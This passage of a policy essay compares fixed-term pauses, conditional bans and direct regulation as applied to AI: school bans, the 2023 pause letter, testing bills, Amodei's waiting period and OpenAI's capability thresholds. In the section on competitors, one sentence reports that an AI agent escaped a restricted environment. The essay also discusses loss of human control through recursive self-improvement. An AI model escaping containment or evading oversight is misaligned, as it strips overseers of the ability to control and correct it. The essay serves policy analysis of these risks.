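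Adaptive regulation depends on someone revising the rules and on the technology being used enough to learn from, and Virginia's review lacked that use. Frequent revision also makes planning harder, because a company planning a data center needs to know roughly what it will have to pay for. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance which rules may change, when, and on what evidence.

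### Thierer's case against precautionary bans

Adam Thierer, who later co-wrote a defense of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, argues against restricting most technologies before they have caused harm. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he contends that a society that plans around worst cases will miss many of the best outcomes. These losses are hard to see because nobody can point to products that companies never developed.

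*Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) also argues that technologies change faster than governments can respond, which scholars call the pacing problem, and that lawmakers rarely return to a subject once they have regulated it. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. Old rules can then block products that their writers did not foresee.

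He prefers soft law, which includes industry codes, technical standards, private certification, agency guidance and supervised trials. These are quicker to change than statutes but harder to enforce. Courts and regulators can still act after harm occurs, for example through product liability suits, recalls and cases against deceptive companies.

Thierer accepts precautionary restrictions in some cases. He considers them most justifiable when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or when it directly threatens "life and limb". He also says threats to humanity's existence need more immediate attention than other risks.

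His evidence on outdated rules counts against conditional bans and permanent regulations more than against fixed-term pauses, which end even if legislators forget about them. The pacing problem could mean that slow legislatures need the extra time a pause gives them, or that they would waste it, as California's did.

Soft law works best when the people a technology harms can put pressure on those who use it. Customers can leave a company that mishandles their data, but a man whom the police wrongly arrest after using a company's software is not that company's customer. He can sue only if he learns that they used it, so the later remedies that Thierer relies on work better alongside a disclosure rule.

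His exceptions also leave room for disagreement. The loss in the invented example is not highly probable, at 30 percent, but it is irreversible, so a pause might pass his test. New York's ban on fingerprint readers in schools would be much harder to justify under that test.

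## The four instruments applied to AI

Apart from the data center moratoria, the clearest examples of AI pauses in force restrict how people use the technology. Pauses on building more capable models exist mostly as proposals and as companies' promises about their own conduct.

### Schools, toys and chatbots

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States paused students' use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. New York City's pause lasts one school year and covers students through eighth grade. That is about 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the district's students, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). High school students may use AI in limited ways, such as learning about AI. The pause exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and for those learning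 English.

The same policy regulates teachers directly. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that they may use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials but not to grade work or counsel students in crisis.

New York's measure is a fixed-term pause. TechSpot's *New York City bans generative AI for elementary and middle school students* describes it as a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year rather than a permanent ban. If the district issues no new policy before the pause ends, its March 2026 guidance, which set no limits by grade, would presumably apply again. Days before classes began, the district had not specified which tools it was banning, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

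The Los Angeles school district restricted generative AI access for students in every grade for the same school year while it develops new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*). A district committee was already re-evaluating AI in classrooms. As in Maine's data center bill, the pause seems to end on schedule whether or not the study is finished.

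*LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks generative AI on the Los Angeles district's laptops and tablets, a step that surprised the school board. Officials who can impose a pause by announcement can usually lift it the same way. Los Angeles and New York have both restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by August.

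Neither district can stop students from using chatbots on their own phones at home, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*. The pauses therefore can't keep students from coming to depend on AI, though preventing dependence is one of the main reasons to pause a technology early. They can still protect class time, and New York may also learn about supervised use before the year is over because it allows tightly controlled pilots in high schools.

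California's Senate Bill 867, as introduced by Senator Steve Padilla in January 2026, was a fixed-term pause. It proposed a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of toys with built-in AI chatbots, which few children yet owned. Padilla wanted the time to write safety rules for them.

For chatbots in general, California has chosen direct regulation. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed child safety laws in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* another bill the legislature passed, which would forbid employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. Like Washington's rule on human review of facial recognition, the bill would allow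 the software to be used but require a person to be involved in the decision.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI development. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

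More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced a new AI company that July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, though he did not present this as compliance with the letter.

Governments turned to direct regulation that let training continue. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and further duties for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

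The phrase "at least six months" also left the end date of the pause open, because the letter did not say who would judge the protocols or what would happen if the laboratories had not finished them.

### When would a ban on superintelligence end?

The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, with no fixed end date, on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. Its signers want the prohibition to stay until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

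Anyone can check whether a statute has passed, because it has a recorded vote and an effective date. But to check whether a consensus exists, someone would have to decide whose opinions count, how many of these people must agree, and how small a chance of disaster qualifies as safe. If 80 percent of AI researchers thought people could control superintelligence and 20 percent expected a catastrophe, a company might call that a consensus, while its critics would point to the 20 percent.

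Public support is easier to measure but less stable, because poll results depend on question wording and recent news. The statement also leaves open whether support in one country would be enough for a technology that could affect every country.

A law could make both conditions checkable by naming someone to certify them. California did this in its nuclear ban, which required the state's Energy Commission to find that an approved disposal technology existed. A law on superintelligence might require a finding from a national academy of sciences and then a referendum. Opponents would still argue over who sat on the academy's panel, but a court could tell whether the panel had reported and how people had voted.

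However, certification would not supply the evidence. Some of what scientists need to know about controlling superintelligence may emerge only from systems close to it, which the prohibition is meant to stop companies from building. If so, the first condition could remain unmet because, as with California's condition, nobody subject to the ban could bring it about.

### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers could not deploy such a system unless they complied with the program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

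The bill is direct regulation with a precondition, though it resembles a moratorium on deployment. Each developer could end the restriction for itself by handing over the required information and taking part in the tests, and the bill does not make deployment depend on a passing result. Developers could continue training models while the restriction applied. The precondition is much like Washington's rule that agencies must publish a report before they use facial recognition.

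The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. When Virginia's rules on facial recognition expired, an older ban on its use by local police came back into force. There is no older federal ban on AI deployment, so if the program expired, developers would be free of it.

A stricter bill would keep each model off the market until an agency approved it. This would be a ban that ended separately for each model, and it would favor caution by default, because a model would stay out of use if the agency did nothing. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill calls for this kind of approval, but only as one of the conditions for ending its moratorium on data centers.

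### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for a federal law but rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

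Most of the plan is direct regulation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a training run, internal deployment or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

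These rules include a short pause. Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He considers it dangerous for a company to let this happen without human intervention and understanding. Anyone wanting to use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models would therefore have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

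Suppose a company finishes training such a model on March 1. Under a 60-day wait, its researchers could not use the model to design or train a successor until April 30. They could continue that work with the previous model, and the wait alone would not stop them from selling the new one. The restriction would then end without a vote or a report, unless the agency had extended it. This is a fixed-term pause on one use of a model, and each major advance starts a new one.

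Much would depend on how "significantly" is defined. A company that released improvements in small steps might argue that no single step was large enough to trigger the waiting period. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, just as they can count neighboring data centers as one project.

Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies that comply from lawsuits, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is the opposite of the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei publicly fought.

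#### What Anthropic adopted, and how much time it buys

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if safety and security have not improved enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Both the waiting period and the delay are voluntary. Like the date in New York's law on school biometrics, January is the earliest the restriction can end, but here the restricted company decides whether to lift it.

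In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that the waits continue as AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
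|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining gains even less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

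Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly short. The calculation assumes that nothing improves during the waits, an assumption Häggström presents as generous to Amodei. Both estimates suggest that a two-week wait would do little more than let a company practice the procedure. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add months, but the extra time is useful only if people have work they can finish in it.

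### Altman and Brockman's moving limits

On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei's plan appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

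To measure progress they suggest perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model reads *N* words or word fragments and gives each one that actually comes next a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

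A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. A company can calculate the score with little computation, and an outsider with access to the model and the same test text can repeat the calculation. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same score may pose different risks.

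The proposal resembles a conditional ban because the companies must stay below the threshold unless someone shows that the safeguards are adequate. Unlike a conditional ban, it does not require a legislature to act. The two executives think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

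That is a fair description of the current proposal, since nobody has set the limit that companies would have to stay within. The structure could still bind companies if a law supplied the missing parts. The most important is an independent judge, because a company that assessed its own safeguards could move the limit whenever it had a better model ready.

| Measure | Status | What ends the restriction | Closest instrument |
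|---|---|---|---|
| New York City and Los Angeles school limits | In force | The end of the 2026–27 school year | Fixed-term pause |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capability research | Voluntary | 14 days after training | Fixed-term pause, repeated for each model |
| SB 867, as introduced | Bill | Four years | Fixed-term pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Public appeal | No set end; scientific consensus and public support come first | Ban with an outside condition |
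| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | The developer's compliance | Direct regulation |
| Amodei's federal plan | Proposal | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Fixed-term pause inside direct regulation |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Ban with an outside condition |

### How pausing AI development differs from banning police software

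Virginia's ban on facial recognition applied to police departments in the state, and it protected Virginians whether or not other states copied it. But companies in several countries develop advanced AI, and a pause at home would not protect anyone if people lost control of a system built abroad. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez try to address this in their bill by banning the export of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Amodei combines limits at home with export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China on safety.

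Compliance is also harder to observe. Police departments buy software through public contracts, and their searches can leave records that a court or an auditor may demand. A large AI data center is visible from the air and uses a lot of power, but an observer can't tell from either whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A breach of Amodei's waiting period might consist only of a researcher asking the new model for help with an experiment.

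Embedded evaluators would help here because they could read internal records and talk to staff, but they would still find it hard to judge the purpose of some research. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, so the company may use a new model for safety research immediately. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could serve both safety and capabilities research. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. An inspector could check the amount of computing used more easily than the purpose of an experiment, although someone would still have to decide which computing counts as research.

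The technology also changes during a pause. Facial recognition improved during California's three-year ban, but the police it restricted were not developing the technology. AI companies are both the restricted users and the developers, and their own models speed up development. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports.

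A study that takes a year may describe models that companies have already replaced. A pause on training alone doesn't avoid this, because companies can keep finding better methods and buying more chips, then use both when the pause ends. A law would also have to restrict research to hold capabilities still, which is more intrusive and harder to check.

### Competitors and China

A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everybody. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

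A federal law would largely solve this problem among American companies by imposing the same wait on all of them. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer for short delays is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

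Lifland agrees that the lead is limited but concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

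The objection is therefore weak against a wait of two or three months under a law that binds every American developer, and much stronger against a pause of several years by one country. A long pause requires either an agreement that both sides can verify or a belief that even losing the race would be better than continuing it. Lifland's opening pause partly avoids this problem because it could end if China refused. But American negotiators would have to decide how long to wait for an answer, and China would have a reason to delay if it expected them to give up soon.

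### Uncertainty when the pause expires

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter raised the question of what anyone would learn in that time. Lifland doubts that even another year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. If that is right, a fixed-term pause would expire before anyone had learned this, and developers would resume under whatever rules existed.

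One reply is that a pause can be worth having without settling that question. Anthropic says its delay let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but a company can finish this kind of work by a known date.

Amodei's plan addresses the objection in another way. The testing, the evaluators and the power to block a model would remain after the wait, so the model would still be regulated if the agency hadn't learned enough in 90 days. The agency could also extend the wait, though a law that allowed unlimited extensions would let it impose an indefinite ban. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension, or to seek a vote after a certain number of days.

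A long pause needs a plan for how it ends. If developers spent a year collecting chips and research ideas, the first model after the pause could be a much larger advance than any before it, and safety tests designed for older models might miss what was new about it. A law could reduce that danger by letting capabilities rise in stages, with tests between them. Altman and Brockman's thresholds could serve this purpose if someone other than the companies set them.
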